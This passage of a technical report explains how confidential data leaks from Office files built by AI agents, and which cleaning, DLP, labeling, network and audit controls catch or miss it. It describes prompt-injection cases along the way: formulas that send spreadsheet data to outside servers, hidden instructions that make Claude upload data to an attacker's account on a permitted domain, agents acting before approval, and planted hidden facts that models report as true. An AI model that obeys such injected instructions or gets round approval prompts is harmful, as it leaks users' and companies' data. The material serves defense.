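- External data fetching: WEBSERVICE, stock data, translation, and functions that query a company's analysis databases.
- External imports: IMPORTDATA, IMPORTXML, IMPORTHTML, IMPORTFEED and FILTERXML.
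- Dynamic references: INDIRECT, which turns text into a cell reference.
- Command execution: Dynamic Data Exchange.
- Code execution: CALL, EVALUATE and FORMULA.
- File system access: IMAGE, and functions that list, open or write files.
- System information: INFO, RTD and REGISTER.ID.

The list is cautious. It includes four Google Sheets import functions and INDIRECT, which many ordinary financial models use. Anthropic classifies IMAGE as file access, although the danger in PromptArmor's test was a web request.

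The usefulness of an approval prompt depends on what it shows. The early "Add visualization" prompt did not show the formula, so even a careful user could approve it without knowing that the formula would send data to a stranger. Anthropic's later red warning shows the full formula.

The red warning sometimes failed to appear in PromptArmor's retest, and the researchers suspected that a language model was deciding when to show it. If so, the warning had the same weakness as the agent it was supposed to check, because a model can misjudge a formula. Ordinary code that checks each formula against a fixed list of function names, such as Anthropic's, would be more predictable. Anthropic may have made the warning more consistent since the retest.

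Other products show approval prompts less often. GPT for Excel and Sheets shows one per session and can then make several edits, according to PromptArmor, and Ramp's agent showed none.

### Can a person catch the leak?

The best argument for approval prompts is that they appear before the formula is entered in the cell, while the user can still stop the web request. A prompt that shows the full formula lets the user see an unfamiliar web address with revenue figures attached, and refuse. The user also has information that a filter lacks, such as whether they asked for a picture and whether the company uses that website.

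An approval prompt works only if the user reads the formula. An analyst who has approved 30 harmless edits in a morning is likely to approve the next one without much thought, and a prompt for every INDIRECT formula would make this worse. Microsoft eventually removed the button for enabling macros in files from the internet, which suggests that warning users had not worked well.

Even a careful reader can have trouble understanding an approval prompt. A formula may refer to cells on another sheet, so the user has to look up what they contain. A short label such as "Add visualization" is easier to understand, but it describes what the edit is supposed to do. If injected instructions have misled the agent about that purpose, a label based on the agent's account will mislead the user too. A clear prompt would name the server and list the data going there in plain words.

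An approval prompt also can't stop a leak if the agent acts before getting approval. ChatGPT for Google Sheets ran a script without asking, and many of Cyberhaven's agents published their reports before the user had replied.

Approval prompts are worth having, but a company shouldn't rely on them for data that must not leak. They are most useful when they are rare and show exactly what data will leave. Companies may also find it hard to check how employees respond to them, since Anthropic leaves Claude for Excel out of its Enterprise audit logs. Only Enterprise customers can send detailed activity records to their own monitoring system.

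### Settings an administrator can change

A setting that blocks a request doesn't depend on the user's attention. It also blocks the legitimate uses of the same feature.

| Setting | Work it would break |
|---|---|
| Turn off linked data types in Excel | Pictures from IMAGE formulas, and cells that fetch facts about companies or places |
| Turn off automatic updates of workbook links | Budgets and reports that take current figures from other workbooks |
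| Block links to file types that Excel refuses to open | Refreshing links to those files; old values stay, but new links show an error |
| Turn off data connections in Excel | Reports that refresh from a database, including connections the user has just made |
| Block Dynamic Data Exchange | Workbooks that get live data from some older programs |
| Allow only signed macros | Employees' own unsigned macros, until somebody signs them |
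| Limit Google Sheets and Apps Script to approved addresses | Import formulas and scripts that use any other address, and some links between spreadsheets |
| Block links from untrusted locations in LibreOffice | Linked pictures, which become empty frames |

The setting for linked data types matters most for the leaks PromptArmor found in Excel. PromptArmor recommends that administrators restrict it for everyone in the organization. The documentation suggests that this would have blocked the picture Claude requested, although PromptArmor doesn't report testing it. Many finance teams could probably do without web pictures in their workbooks, but the choice would be harder for a retailer that shows a photo beside every product.

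Turning off workbook links or data connections would be more disruptive, because finance departments use them to avoid copying figures by hand. If employees respond by pasting the data into each workbook, the company will have fewer outbound requests but more copies of confidential data. Keeping the default prompt may be a better compromise.

Google's list of approved addresses is more precise than its banner. An administrator can approve up to 1,000 addresses and block the rest, for scripts as well as formulas. Google advises administrators to first check the log of addresses that employees' spreadsheets have used in the past six months. The list is available only in certain paid editions. Data can still leak through an approved site if outsiders can use that site to collect it.

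Microsoft's Baseline Security Mode produces a report on what each of its settings would affect, and Microsoft recommends first turning on the settings that show no impact. When Microsoft tried this on its own staff, it found that some of their work depended on old file formats it planned to block. Munck puts the rules on Dynamic Data Exchange, old file formats and macro signing in separate packages because those rules cause trouble in some organizations.

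## How is a file cleaned before release?

Cleaning a file means removing everything its recipient does not need and everything that can contact a server. The four main methods, from least to most strict, are running Office's built-in Document Inspector, replacing formulas and links with plain values, putting the file through content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) software, and sending a flat copy such as a PDF.

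Stricter cleaning methods usually leave the recipient with a less useful Office file, such as one where changing an assumption no longer updates the total. But they don't always remove more hidden content. Document Inspector can delete a hidden sheet, while at least one CDR product has no documented setting for doing so.

### Document Inspector

Word, Excel and PowerPoint include Document Inspector, in the File menu under "Check for Issues". It searches the open file for several kinds of hidden content, lists what it finds and offers a "Remove All" button for each kind. In all three programs it can remove comments, metadata, custom XML data and objects set to be invisible. It also removes tracked changes and hidden text from Word documents; hidden rows, columns and sheets from workbooks; and speaker notes and most off-slide objects from presentations.

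Other items only produce a warning. In a workbook, these include links to other workbooks, embedded files, macros, scenarios, hidden names and the copies of data behind pivot tables. Microsoft says that removing them automatically might stop the workbook from working, so the user has to delete them by hand or replace them with something harmless, such as a static picture. The tool therefore won't remove the kind of data that Islington Council and the Blackpool hospital trust published by mistake. A user who clicks every "Remove All" button but ignores the warnings will still send it.

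The tool finds hidden text in Word only if someone hid it with the font setting, and it doesn't detect objects covered by other objects. It can't remove pictures from speaker notes.

Cleaning should also be the last thing anyone does to the file. Document Inspector removes a workbook's stored location, for example, but Excel can add it back if someone reopens and saves the workbook.

Recipients lose little when a file is cleaned, since few need the sender's comments or old metadata. Cleaning is riskier for the sender, because deleting a hidden sheet can change the results of formulas that use it, and "Undo" may not restore the sheet. Microsoft recommends working on a copy.

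### Plain values instead of formulas and links

Excel can replace a formula with its current result, so that a total becomes an ordinary number. This removes any formula in the cell that fetches something from a web server or links to another workbook. If someone pastes a pivot table's payroll summary into a new workbook as plain values, the new file has the averages but no copy of the payroll data behind them.

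Changing the cells doesn't change the rest of the workbook. Microsoft notes that links to other workbooks can also be in defined names, text boxes, shapes, and chart titles and data series. Hidden sheets, comments and the author's name also remain.

Replacing a formula with its stored result also makes any out-of-date number permanent, because the recipient can no longer correct it by recalculating. Excel should therefore recalculate the workbook first. Someone needs to check for web formulas before this step, because recalculating can cause them to send requests. Word has a similar problem with fields that take their text from custom XML data. Document Inspector turns such a field into ordinary text using its last value, which may be out of date.

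Removing the formulas from a table of survey results won't matter to its readers, but a client who has paid for a financial model needs the formulas to recalculate the results with new inputs.

### Why official guidance starts from what is allowed

Both methods depend on somebody knowing what to remove. In Microsoft's example of how this can fail, two colleagues edit a presentation in a current version of PowerPoint, which records who made changes and when. A third colleague opens it in an older version and runs Document Inspector, which can't detect or remove that record because that version of the tool predates the feature.

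Any list of things to delete goes out of date when the file format gains a feature, and stays that way until someone adds the feature to the list. A list of permitted elements fails more safely, because the software leaves out any element that is not on the list.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) published guidance on inspecting and sanitizing OOXML files in June 2010. The NSA wrote it for developers of cleaning software and warned in its summary that Office programs can store arbitrary data in a document, including video, sound and hidden text. OOXML stores most of its content in a language called XML. In separate guidance on XML, the NSA recommends checking data that enters or leaves a sensitive network against a complete description of what the data may contain. This description can be stricter than the one used inside the network.

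The Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026), which covers files passing between networks in either direction, similarly tells organizations to accept only approved file types, check that each file follows the rules of its format, and block any file they can't inspect. Organizations should hold files that look suspicious until someone has reviewed them. The agency makes the same argument about websites, where it considers even a very generous list of allowed addresses safer than relying only on a list of malicious ones.

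New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, writes in *Content Filtering*, part of its manual, that each file type an organization stops accepting leaves attackers one fewer source of vulnerabilities. The GCSB considers converting a file to another format more secure than sanitizing it, and tells agencies to sanitize when conversion isn't appropriate.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published new guidance on moving data between networks in May 2026. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* describes the recommended approach as a sequence of steps that build confidence in the data as it moves. The NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) warns against treating the task as a job for a single appliance between two networks. A vendor that advertises compliance with the NCSC's older designs for importing and exporting data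 is citing advice that the NCSC is phasing out.

The NCSC wrote this for organizations that expect targeted attacks and would be badly harmed by one. A small consultancy can apply the same principle without a defense ministry's equipment by starting each client file from a clean template and adding only what the client needs.

Software that allows only known-good elements may drop a harmless chart or font that nobody thought to permit. It also can't identify which of the permitted figures are confidential.

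### Content disarm and reconstruction

Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) software takes a file apart and builds a new one from the elements its rules classify as safe, without first having to determine whether the original was malicious.

Actual products combine rebuilding with a good deal of deletion. OPSWAT's *Advanced Configurations*, the documentation for Deep CDR, describes how an administrator can choose what to remove from each file type, such as macros but not hyperlinks. For Excel, the options include removing metadata, comments, custom XML data, embedded files, Dynamic Data Exchange, links to external sheets and external data connections. The software can also check the structure of the ZIP archive and its XML, and clean files embedded inside other files. For several options, the documentation cites sections of the NSA's 2010 guidance by number, so that guidance still influences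 products 16 years later.

What remains in a file after cleaning depends on the software's settings. For example, an administrator can have it remove every hyperlink or only list them. For leaks, the content that no documented option covers matters more. OPSWAT documents an option for hidden text in Word, but none for hidden sheets or pivot table data in Excel or for speaker notes in PowerPoint. Its software can clean the workbook embedded behind a chart, but OPSWAT doesn't document removing the columns that the chart doesn't use.

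The recipient loses whatever the administrator chose to remove. A report may lose nothing of value, but a workbook that depends on macros or a live database connection will stop working without them.

#### Tests of CDR products

CDR has done very well in independent tests, but those tests used incoming attacks. SE Labs' *Content Disarm and Reconstruction (CDR)* describes a test in which the laboratory hid threats in common file types, including Office documents, web pages and archives, and had Deep CDR clean them. OPSWAT (2024), which makes Deep CDR, announced that the product had scored 100% for protection and accuracy.

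A few months later, OPSWAT reported another 100% score, this time from the testing company SecureIQLab. SecureIQLab's *2024 Content Disarm and Reconstruction Validation Report* (2024) also covers fidelity, or how closely the cleaned files matched the originals. Without a fidelity test, a product could score perfectly by deleting everything.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA tried a different design, running email attachments through three CDR products in a row, each cleaning the output of the one before. According to *New Study From CISA CDR Reduces Risk Content In Files By 98*, by Sasa Software, which sells CDR software, this reduced risky content by more than 98% compared with a control that looked for known threats without running the files. The CISA official who presented the method said that single products were highly effective but that several in sequence did much better. The 98% figure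 is for all three products together, so a company that buys only one probably won't get the same result.

Academic evidence is more limited. *Content Disarm and Reconstruction of RTF Files a Zero File Trust Methodology* says that the large literature on CDR stresses its importance but lacks detailed discussion of its effectiveness and drawbacks. The study measured how many threats its own system prevented and how the cleaned documents looked. It covered RTF, an older text format, so its results may not apply to OOXML.

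#### Using CDR on outgoing files

Most CDR products are designed to protect the recipient of a file from its sender, but cleaning an outgoing file has to protect the sender from the recipient. If a cleaned workbook still contained a hidden staff list, it would pass a malware test, but the company that sent it would have leaked the list.

According to Logiq, a British consultancy, the concern with exporting information is that it may reach a wider audience, get less protection or become harder to recall. When people move data by hand, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (2026) requires a scan of incoming data for malicious and active content, and a check of outgoing data for protective markings, such as a secrecy classification. For exports from secret systems, the agency adds keyword searches and approval by a trusted reviewer, who digitally signs the data that may leave.

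Some vendors sell CDR for both incoming and outgoing files. Everfox's *Content Disarm & Reconstruction Solutions*, for example, advertises both. A buyer who wants to prevent leaks needs to know which kinds of hidden content the product removes from outgoing files, because a malware score doesn't show this.

### PDFs, pictures and CSV files

The strictest method is to convert the file to a format that cannot store most hidden content. The Australian guidance gives the examples of converting Word documents to PDFs, PowerPoint presentations to pictures and Excel workbooks to CSV files.

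Government Security Guidance's *How to Publish Information Safely*, a British checklist, lists conversion to CSV first among its steps for spreadsheets. It also cites an ICO notice that placed a moratorium on publishing original source spreadsheets on online platforms. A CSV file holds a single table, so it can't include a forgotten second sheet. Excel exports hidden rows as ordinary lines, so they stay in the file but a reviewer can see them. The recipient loses the formulas, charts and formatting. The exported text still needs a check for anything that a spreadsheet program would treat as a formula.

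*NSA redacting with confidence*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the NSA's warning that "merely converting an MS Word document to PDF" does not automatically remove all metadata. According to the NSA's *Publication Risks and Countermeasures*, a PDF, including one made from an Office file, can contain hidden data such as the author's username and interim editing comments. Comments and tracked changes can also be visible in the PDF, since Word prints them unless the user turns off "Print Markup".

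A rasterized PDF goes further by turning each page into a picture. OPSWAT offers this for Word and Excel files. The picture contains what was on the page but none of the formulas, links or hidden sheets behind it, though the PDF can still have its own metadata. The recipient can no longer search the text, copy a figure or change a number, and a screen reader can't read the page unless other software first recognizes the text. This format suits a signed-off quotation better than a budget the client has to work with.

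### One workbook, four methods

Suppose an agent prepares a price quotation for a client in Excel. One formula takes hourly rates from an internal workbook. A hidden sheet lists the company's costs. The total cell still stores the result from before the agent changed a discount, and the metadata names the employee who made last year's quotation. The agent has also put the company's profit margin in a visible cell beside the total.

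The table shows how each of the four methods handles each problem. The CDR column assumes that the administrator has turned on all the relevant settings in OPSWAT's documentation except conversion to PDF.

| Problem | Document Inspector | Plain values | CDR | Rasterized PDF of the visible sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the internal workbook | Warns, but leaves it | Gone from the cell; may remain in names or charts | Removed | Gone |
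| Hidden sheet of costs | Removed, but formulas that use it may break | Stays | Stays | Gone |
| Old stored total | Stays | Permanent, unless Excel recalculates first | Stays | Permanent, unless Excel recalculates first |
| Employee's name in the metadata | Removed | Stays | Removed | May carry over to the PDF's metadata |
| Profit margin in a visible cell | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |

No single method solves all five problems, and the order in which the company uses the methods matters. If it starts with Document Inspector, deleting the costs sheet may turn the total into an error. CDR removes the link, so if the company runs it first, Excel can no longer fetch the current rates.

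It's safer to recalculate first, on a computer that can reach the internal workbook, and then replace the formulas with values. The total then no longer depends on the costs sheet, so Document Inspector can delete the sheet without breaking anything. It can remove the employee's name at the same time. The company can then send a PDF made from this workbook, or the workbook itself after removing any links left in names or charts.

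The profit margin remains after every cleaning step, including conversion to a picture. The Australian guidance recommends manual inspection for content that automated systems may miss. The best person to inspect this quotation is someone who knows the company's prices, even if they know nothing about file formats.

### Labels that identify AI-made content

Some hidden data is meant to inform the recipient. An AI product may mark a file as AI-generated, for example with a custom property in the document's metadata or a provenance record attached to a picture. Cleaning software can't distinguish this useful metadata from unneeded metadata, such as the author's name, by location alone.

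Document Inspector removes custom properties along with other metadata. In Word it can also remove headers, footers and watermarks, so even a visible "AI-generated" label at the bottom of each page may disappear. The GCSB's examples of sanitizing include deleting document properties from Office files and metadata from JPEGs. A company that follows such advice carefully could strip the marks from everything it sends without meaning to hide anything.

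Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that it is artificial. The duty began to apply on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to give systems already on the market until 2 December, which has also passed.

The article defines its scope by kind of content rather than file format, so it seems to cover both AI-written text in a Word report and a generated picture on a slide. A workbook is harder to classify, because a column of calculated figures isn't obviously synthetic text. The article exempts AI that only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially change what the user supplied. That exemption could cover an add-in that tidies a paragraph, but probably not an agent that writes the whole report.

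This marking duty applies to the provider of the AI system, not to the customer who later cleans the file. Customers have separate duties to disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An ordinary price quotation to a client would rarely need disclosure under these rules, but a public body's AI-written report might.

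A company can avoid most of the conflict by deciding which marks to keep. OPSWAT's software can remove every custom property unless both its name and value match an entry on an approved list. This keeps a fixed label such as "AI-generated: yes" but removes unapproved data stored under the same name. It also removes marks whose value differs from file to file, such as a unique document number. That may be a reasonable loss, since the number could reveal which employee or account produced the file.

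The alternative is to add the label after cleaning. This order also suits digital signatures, which show whether anyone has changed a file since its author signed it. Microsoft's *Use the Document Inspector* recommends running the tool before signing. The tool can't automatically remove content from a signed document.

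## What do data loss prevention, labels and network limits catch?

Data loss prevention (DLP) software tries to distinguish confidential information, such as an unannounced profit margin, from information the company has already made public before a file or message leaves the company. Cleaning software can't do this. Microsoft and Google include DLP in some of their business subscriptions, along with labels that record how confidential a file is. Companies can also limit which servers their computers and agents contact. These controls work best when somebody has already identified the data, the file or the server, which nobody has done for a paragraph an agent has just written.

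### How DLP software inspects a file

DLP software has to unpack an Office file and convert it to plain text before scanning it. Gmail converts a message and its attachments into a single file for scanning, according to Google's *View DLP content and rule size limits*. If the text extraction skips part of a file, the scan can't detect anything in that part.

The software then searches the text for patterns. A payment card number, for example, has a standard length and a final digit calculated from the others. Microsoft's DLP product, Purview, combines patterns and keywords with such checks, and looks for supporting evidence nearby, such as the word "expires". Google's *DLP for Drive FAQ* explains that its system estimates how probable a match is, so it can miss sensitive data and flag harmless data.

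Patterns are little help in detecting salaries or clients' names, which look like any other numbers and names. A company can instead give Purview a database of exact values to look for, which Microsoft calls exact data match. A police force that had loaded its staff records this way would have had a fair chance of stopping a workbook like the PSNI's.

A fingerprint is a compact record of a known document's wording. Microsoft designed Purview's version for forms. An administrator uploads a blank patent application, for instance, and Purview recognizes completed ones by the standard text they share. An exact match requires identical text, and Microsoft notes that even converting a file to a newer format can prevent one. For a partial match, the administrator chooses a threshold between 30% and 90% of the text. A lower threshold misses less but causes more false alarms. Skyhigh Security sells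 a product that also fingerprints ordinary documents, and claims in *About Enhanced Index Document Matching (IDM) Fingerprints* that the product can detect any part of their text.

Trained classifiers sort documents by type, such as contracts or financial statements, without needing particular words or numbers. Google's version used to require administrators to label example files by hand. In August 2026, Google opened a beta test in which administrators write instructions and its Gemini models label the files (Google, 2026). Google claims this improves accuracy on large collections but gives no figures.

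### What the products read, and where they act

Google's DLP for Drive scans the text of Office files, along with file names, labels and suggested edits. It doesn't scan comments in Google's own document formats or the contents of password-protected files, and it analyzes only the first 10 MB of extracted text. In Chrome, the limit for a spreadsheet is 50,000 cells, which a staff list with ten columns reaches at 5,000 people.

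Microsoft's *Purview* (2024) announced that Purview on Windows computers would also scan custom properties in the metadata of Office files and files embedded in them, such as a Word document inside a workbook. Microsoft expected to finish the rollout by March 2025. The workbook behind a chart is also an embedded file, so this might catch a leak like the one in the Danish hospital's presentation. But the announcement doesn't mention charts or the copies of data behind pivot tables, so a company that depends on this should test it with dummy data.

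Some products also read text in pictures. OPSWAT's *Supported File Types* lists text recognition for PowerPoint files. This could find an account number in a screenshot, but the vendor's list doesn't show how well the recognition works.

Data loss prevention software acts only at the points a company has connected it to. Microsoft Purview can stop someone from copying a file from a device to a USB drive or pasting sensitive data into an AI website. It also scans each new email. In cloud storage, Purview and Google's software can block sharing with outsiders. If an agent saves a report to the company's OneDrive, a rule can apply to it. But if the agent publishes the report directly from its vendor's sandbox, the file may never pass a point the company monitors.

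Many data loss prevention (DLP) rules only warn the user, who can then share the file anyway. Microsoft's *Data loss prevention overview*, an older page, describes DLP as protection against accidental sharing, because a determined user will find another way. Agents can resemble both accidental and determined users. The coding agents that Glow studied weren't trying to leak anything, but they still found ways around obstacles.

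### Do files made by AI assistants inherit labels?

A sensitivity label is a tag, such as "General" or "Confidential", in a file's metadata. According to Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels*, the label stays with the file wherever someone saves it. A DLP rule can block a file based on its label alone, even if it finds no match in the text. A label can also encrypt the file so that only authorized people can open it. Encryption protects hidden content too, because outsiders can't unhide sheets in a workbook they can't open.

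According to Microsoft, when someone uses Copilot in Word, PowerPoint or Outlook to create content from a labeled file, the new content automatically gets the same label and protection. If there are several sources, Copilot uses the highest-priority label, normally the most restrictive. For example, a proposal based on a "Highly Confidential" financial analysis and a "Confidential" briefing is labeled "Highly Confidential". The user can still change the label afterwards.

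Excel is not on the list of supported programs, and Microsoft names the same three programs for Copilot Cowork. When Microsoft announced its Word, Excel and PowerPoint agents, it made the broader claim that the Office files they save in OneDrive inherit sensitivity labels. On its help page for those agents, Microsoft says only that they respect labels when they retrieve data. Whether Excel files inherit labels matters because a workbook can hide far more data than a Word document. A company could find out by asking the Excel agent to summarize a labeled test file and checking whether the new workbook has the label.

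Microsoft also documents several exceptions:

- A label on a Teams team or a SharePoint site doesn't apply to the items inside, so Copilot can't inherit it from them.
- Copilot doesn't recognize the labels that protect Teams meetings and chats.
- Copilot Chat doesn't recognize labels on data that it gets from outside Microsoft 365 through plugins and connectors.
- Inheritance doesn't work if users set the encryption permissions themselves, or if somebody encrypted the file separately from its label.

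Copilot doesn't put data from encrypted sources in the new file. Chats are riskier, because a confidential remark in a Teams chat can end up in a Word report that has no label to show where it came from.

Copying and pasting can also lose the label. In a 2025 forum post, *How to apply automatically a sensitivity label from clipboard?*, an administrator (Ingo-Hampe) described users who had Copilot summarize a confidential document and then pasted the summary into an email, which kept its "General" label. This is one organization's experience, but it fits Microsoft's documentation of a related check. According to *Learn about Endpoint data loss prevention*, when someone pastes text into a restricted website, Purview evaluates only the pasted text and ignores the classification of its source.

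Microsoft's label inheritance rules cover its own assistants, so a company that uses Claude or ChatGPT to build files in a separate sandbox can't assume that labels will carry over. Microsoft advises organizations to decide how inheritance should work for agents that use sources outside Microsoft's labeling system.

In Google Workspace, users, default settings, DLP rules, AI classification and other software can all label a Drive file. Google doesn't list a way for AI-written text to inherit labels from its sources, and its labels don't appear on files downloaded from Drive. Virtru's *CSE Label Copy Behavior in Google Workspace* explains that an administrator can choose to have a label follow a copy of a file, but a summary of the file doesn't count as a copy.

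Google relies more on restricting what its assistant reads. According to Google's privacy guide for Gemini, the assistant won't retrieve a file that the user isn't allowed to download, print or copy. If people outside the company can open a document, Gemini by default doesn't use the company's other Drive files and emails when it writes there. This would help a consultant who drafts a presentation in a folder the client can already see, but not one who drafts it privately and shares it later. Google also runs its DLP rules on Gemini's text once the user inserts it into a document or an email.

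### When an agent has reworded the data

If an agent turns a confidential board paper into three bullet points and a chart, neither a pattern nor a fingerprint is likely to match the bullet points, because they contain no card numbers and share little wording with the paper. A classifier might recognize them as financial information, but it can't determine from the text whether the company has already published the figures. The chart may show only a few labels and bars, but exact data match could find the original figures if the workbook behind the chart contains them and the software opens that workbook.

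The alternative is to track where data came from, so that software doesn't have to recognize it in its new form. Label inheritance is the simplest version of this. Microsoft says Purview's audit log can also list the Microsoft 365 files Copilot accessed while answering a request, along with their labels. An investigator could later use the log to find out that a presentation drew on a board paper, but the manager who approves the presentation won't normally see the log.

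Tracking by source tends to mark too much as confidential. If an agent reads 50 emails and one is labeled "Highly Confidential", the finished report may get that label even if it contains nothing from that email. Users who see this often will get used to lowering the label, and may then lower it even when it is correct.

Several security companies, including Cyberhaven, sell "data lineage" products, which track information as people copy it from one file or program to another. The vendors claim these products catch leaks that pattern matching misses, but Cyberhaven's experiment with agents didn't test that claim.

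The best test results come from research prototypes. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a system that records where each piece of data came from and who may receive it. Ordinary code checks this record before the agent can send anything. In simulated email, banking and travel tasks, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an agent without it. But the tests didn't cover Office files, and CaMeL needs someone to write the rules on who may receive what.

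A company can also keep the agent from reading the data at all, for example by using Purview to stop Copilot from processing files with certain labels. Microsoft extended this to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in any location, including the user's own computer, from April 2026 (*DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, 2026). Microsoft's newer agents have not always launched with the same protection. Copilot Cowork became generally available that June with DLP support still "coming soon", according to Collab365's *Copilot Cowork reaches GA with SharePoint permission stakes*.

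### Network limits on the agent

An agent's sandbox may have no network access, or access only to a list of approved domains. An agent that writes code often needs the approved domains to download software packages. The list stops data from going to other servers, but it doesn't control what happens at the approved ones.

In October 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that Claude's sandbox could leak data even with its network access restricted. Hidden instructions could make Claude upload a user's data to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own domain, which was on the permitted list. The filter checked the domain but not whose account received the data.

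Anthropic first closed the report as out of scope, treating the problem as a model safety issue. Within days it reversed that decision and confirmed that researchers should report such leaks as security vulnerabilities. Its documentation had already warned that the feature could put data at risk, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. Few people will watch an agent that closely, since they use one so that they can do something else while it works. In January 2026, PromptArmor demonstrated the same weakness in Claude Cowork and wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged the problem but not fixed it.

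If anyone can open an account at an approved domain, the domain's owner also has to make sure that an agent can upload data only to the account of the user it works for.

### Network limits where people open the file

A company can also limit which addresses can be reached from the computers on which people open files. If a firewall allows only known addresses, a formula in a workbook can't reach a stranger's server, even if the user has clicked through every warning in Excel. This is hard to apply in an ordinary office, where people visit new websites every day. Many companies therefore block only addresses with a bad reputation, which an attacker's new server may not have yet.

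DLP software can also inspect some web traffic. Microsoft says this part of Purview can monitor data sent to cloud services such as ChatGPT, and its catalog covers more than 34,000 of them. A spreadsheet's request for a picture from an unlisted server is a different kind of traffic, which Purview may not detect. When Gmail scans an email, it doesn't scan the content that a link leads to.

The company that sends a file can't control the recipient's network, and a laptop at home may not be behind the office firewall. Cloud services can also make the request themselves, as in one of the ReLeak attacks, and a firewall at the customer's office won't detect it.

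### What these controls catch and miss

Data loss prevention software, labels and network limits most reliably catch known identifiers, labeled files and transfers to unknown destinations. They are much less reliable when an agent rewords information from an unlabeled source or sends it to a service the company already trusts.

| Leak | Control most likely to catch it | What that depends on |
|---|---|---|
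| A confidential file attached whole to an email | DLP rule based on the label | Somebody labeled the file |
| A staff list on a forgotten sheet | Pattern matching or exact data match | The extractor reads that sheet |
| An account number in a screenshot | DLP with text recognition | The product reads pictures inside Office files |
| A reworded figure from a board paper | Label inheritance | The paper had a label, and the AI tool supports inheritance |
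| A formula that contacts an unknown server | Firewall that allows only known addresses | The computer is behind the firewall |
| An upload through a permitted domain | None of them reliably | The domain's owner restricts which accounts can receive data |

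## How can a finished file be audited?

An audit checks the exact cleaned copy that will leave the company for anything the cleaning missed, including confidential facts that cleaning software can't recognize. Most of this work doesn't require Word, Excel or PowerPoint. A script can unpack the file, which is a ZIP archive, and read its parts as plain data without calculating formulas or loading linked pictures.

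### Six steps

The early steps are mechanical, and the last needs someone who knows the client.

1. List every part in the archive and compare the list with what the file should contain. A one-sheet price list should have one worksheet, so a second worksheet or a copy of pivot table data needs an explanation. An embedded workbook is an archive too and needs its own audit.
2. List every external reference. A script can collect them from the relationship files. Pictures, templates and workbooks that load automatically deserve attention first.
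3. List the formulas by function. A financial model may contain 5,000 formulas but only 20 different functions, and a reviewer can read a list of 20 in a minute. A single IMAGE or WEBSERVICE formula then stands out. The functions for which Claude for Excel asks for confirmation make a reasonable watch list.
4. Compare the hidden content with the visible content. Anything that the file stores but the default view leaves out needs a reason to be there.
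5. Compare the metadata with the company's policy. The policy might allow the company's name and an "AI-generated" label, for example, and nothing else.
6. Compare the file with the task and its sources. Someone has to decide whether the recipient should have each fact, and whether the agent took it from a source it was allowed to use.

The first step would have flagged the PSNI's workbook, because the archive contained a worksheet that nobody expected. A confidential profit margin in a visible cell would not be detected by any of the first five steps.

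### Open-source inspection tools

No single free tool covers all six steps. The best-known collection for examining Office files is oletools, a set of Python programs for finding malicious content. Its oleid program gives a quick overview and reports features including macros and external relationships, according to Palo Alto Networks, whose security software can run it. The oleobj program has detected links to outside objects in OOXML files since 2019, according to oletools' *Releases*. Vertex Project announced a separately maintained edition of oletools in May 2026 (*vtx oletools*, 2026).

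| Tool | What it reports | Step it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| oleid | Whether the file has macros or external relationships | 2 |
| oleobj | Embedded objects, and links to objects outside the file | 1 and 2 |
| msodde | Dynamic Data Exchange links, including those in CSV files | 2 and 3 |
| olevba | The source code of macros | 3 |
| openpyxl | Formulas, stored results, and whether each sheet is hidden | 3 and 4 |
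| markitdown and Apache Tika | The file's text, including much of its hidden text | 4 |
| Validator in Microsoft's Open XML SDK | Breaches of the file format's rules | None directly |

The table includes the validator because people may assume that a valid file has no hidden content. Liu and colleagues ran it on 210 files in which they had planted facts that Office didn't show. It reported no errors in any of them, because hidden content is a normal part of the format.

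### Why extracted text is not enough

Two studies from 2026 show that the text extracted from a file can differ considerably from the page. Converting the file to text for a person or an AI model to read is therefore an unreliable shortcut for the fourth step.

In August, Liu and colleagues published a search of the OOXML specification for constructions that make a valid file show one fact in Office and give an extractor a different one. They used a language model to find 639 candidates. They tried to build a small test file for each, and checked what Office displayed and what 13 extractors produced. After they removed duplicates and out-of-scope cases, 21 constructions in six classes remained.

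| Class | Source of the difference | Constructions |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | The stored value differs from the displayed value | 5 |
| State | A setting, such as a filter, keeps content out of the current view | 6 |
| Visibility | Office doesn't display a piece of text or an object | 3 |
| Compatibility | The file holds alternative versions of the same content | 2 |
| Scope | An extractor treats descriptions or link addresses as document text | 3 |
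| Linearization | An extractor flattens structured content into plain text | 2 |

All 13 extractors produced at least one fact that Office didn't show. Fourteen of the 21 constructions affected at least two thirds of the extractors that could read the format, and the other seven affected a third or fewer. Converters that try to capture as much text as possible exposed the most. Microsoft's markitdown exposed 17.

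The researchers then put each construction into ten realistic files based on excerpts from financial reports. They sent each of the 210 files ten times to each of four interfaces that let software submit Office documents to a model, for a total of 8,400 trials. In each trial, they asked an ordinary question or requested a summary. GLM 5.2 reported the unseen fact as true in 48% of trials and Kimi K2.6 in 76%, with GPT-5.5 and Qwen in between. When the researchers removed the planted facts from the files, no model reported them. The percentages give each construction equal weight, so they don't show how often this happens with ordinary documents.

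Asking the same question ten times produced the same outcome every time for 826 of the 840 combinations of file and interface. Three Claude models of different sizes also exposed the same 16 constructions, because Claude's chat application uses the same extraction software for all of them. But a newer version of one extractor read content the older one had skipped, so a company that updates its extractor should test it again.

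Li examined ten extractors in November 2026 and found 19 places where at least one exposed text that people can't see in the default view, and 12 where at least one dropped text that people can see. PowerPoint extractors mostly exposed hidden text, while Word extractors mostly dropped visible text outside the main body, such as footers. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors gave a cell's stored value when Excel displayed something else. Four of the five PowerPoint extractors put a slide's text boxes in a different order from the one a reader would follow.

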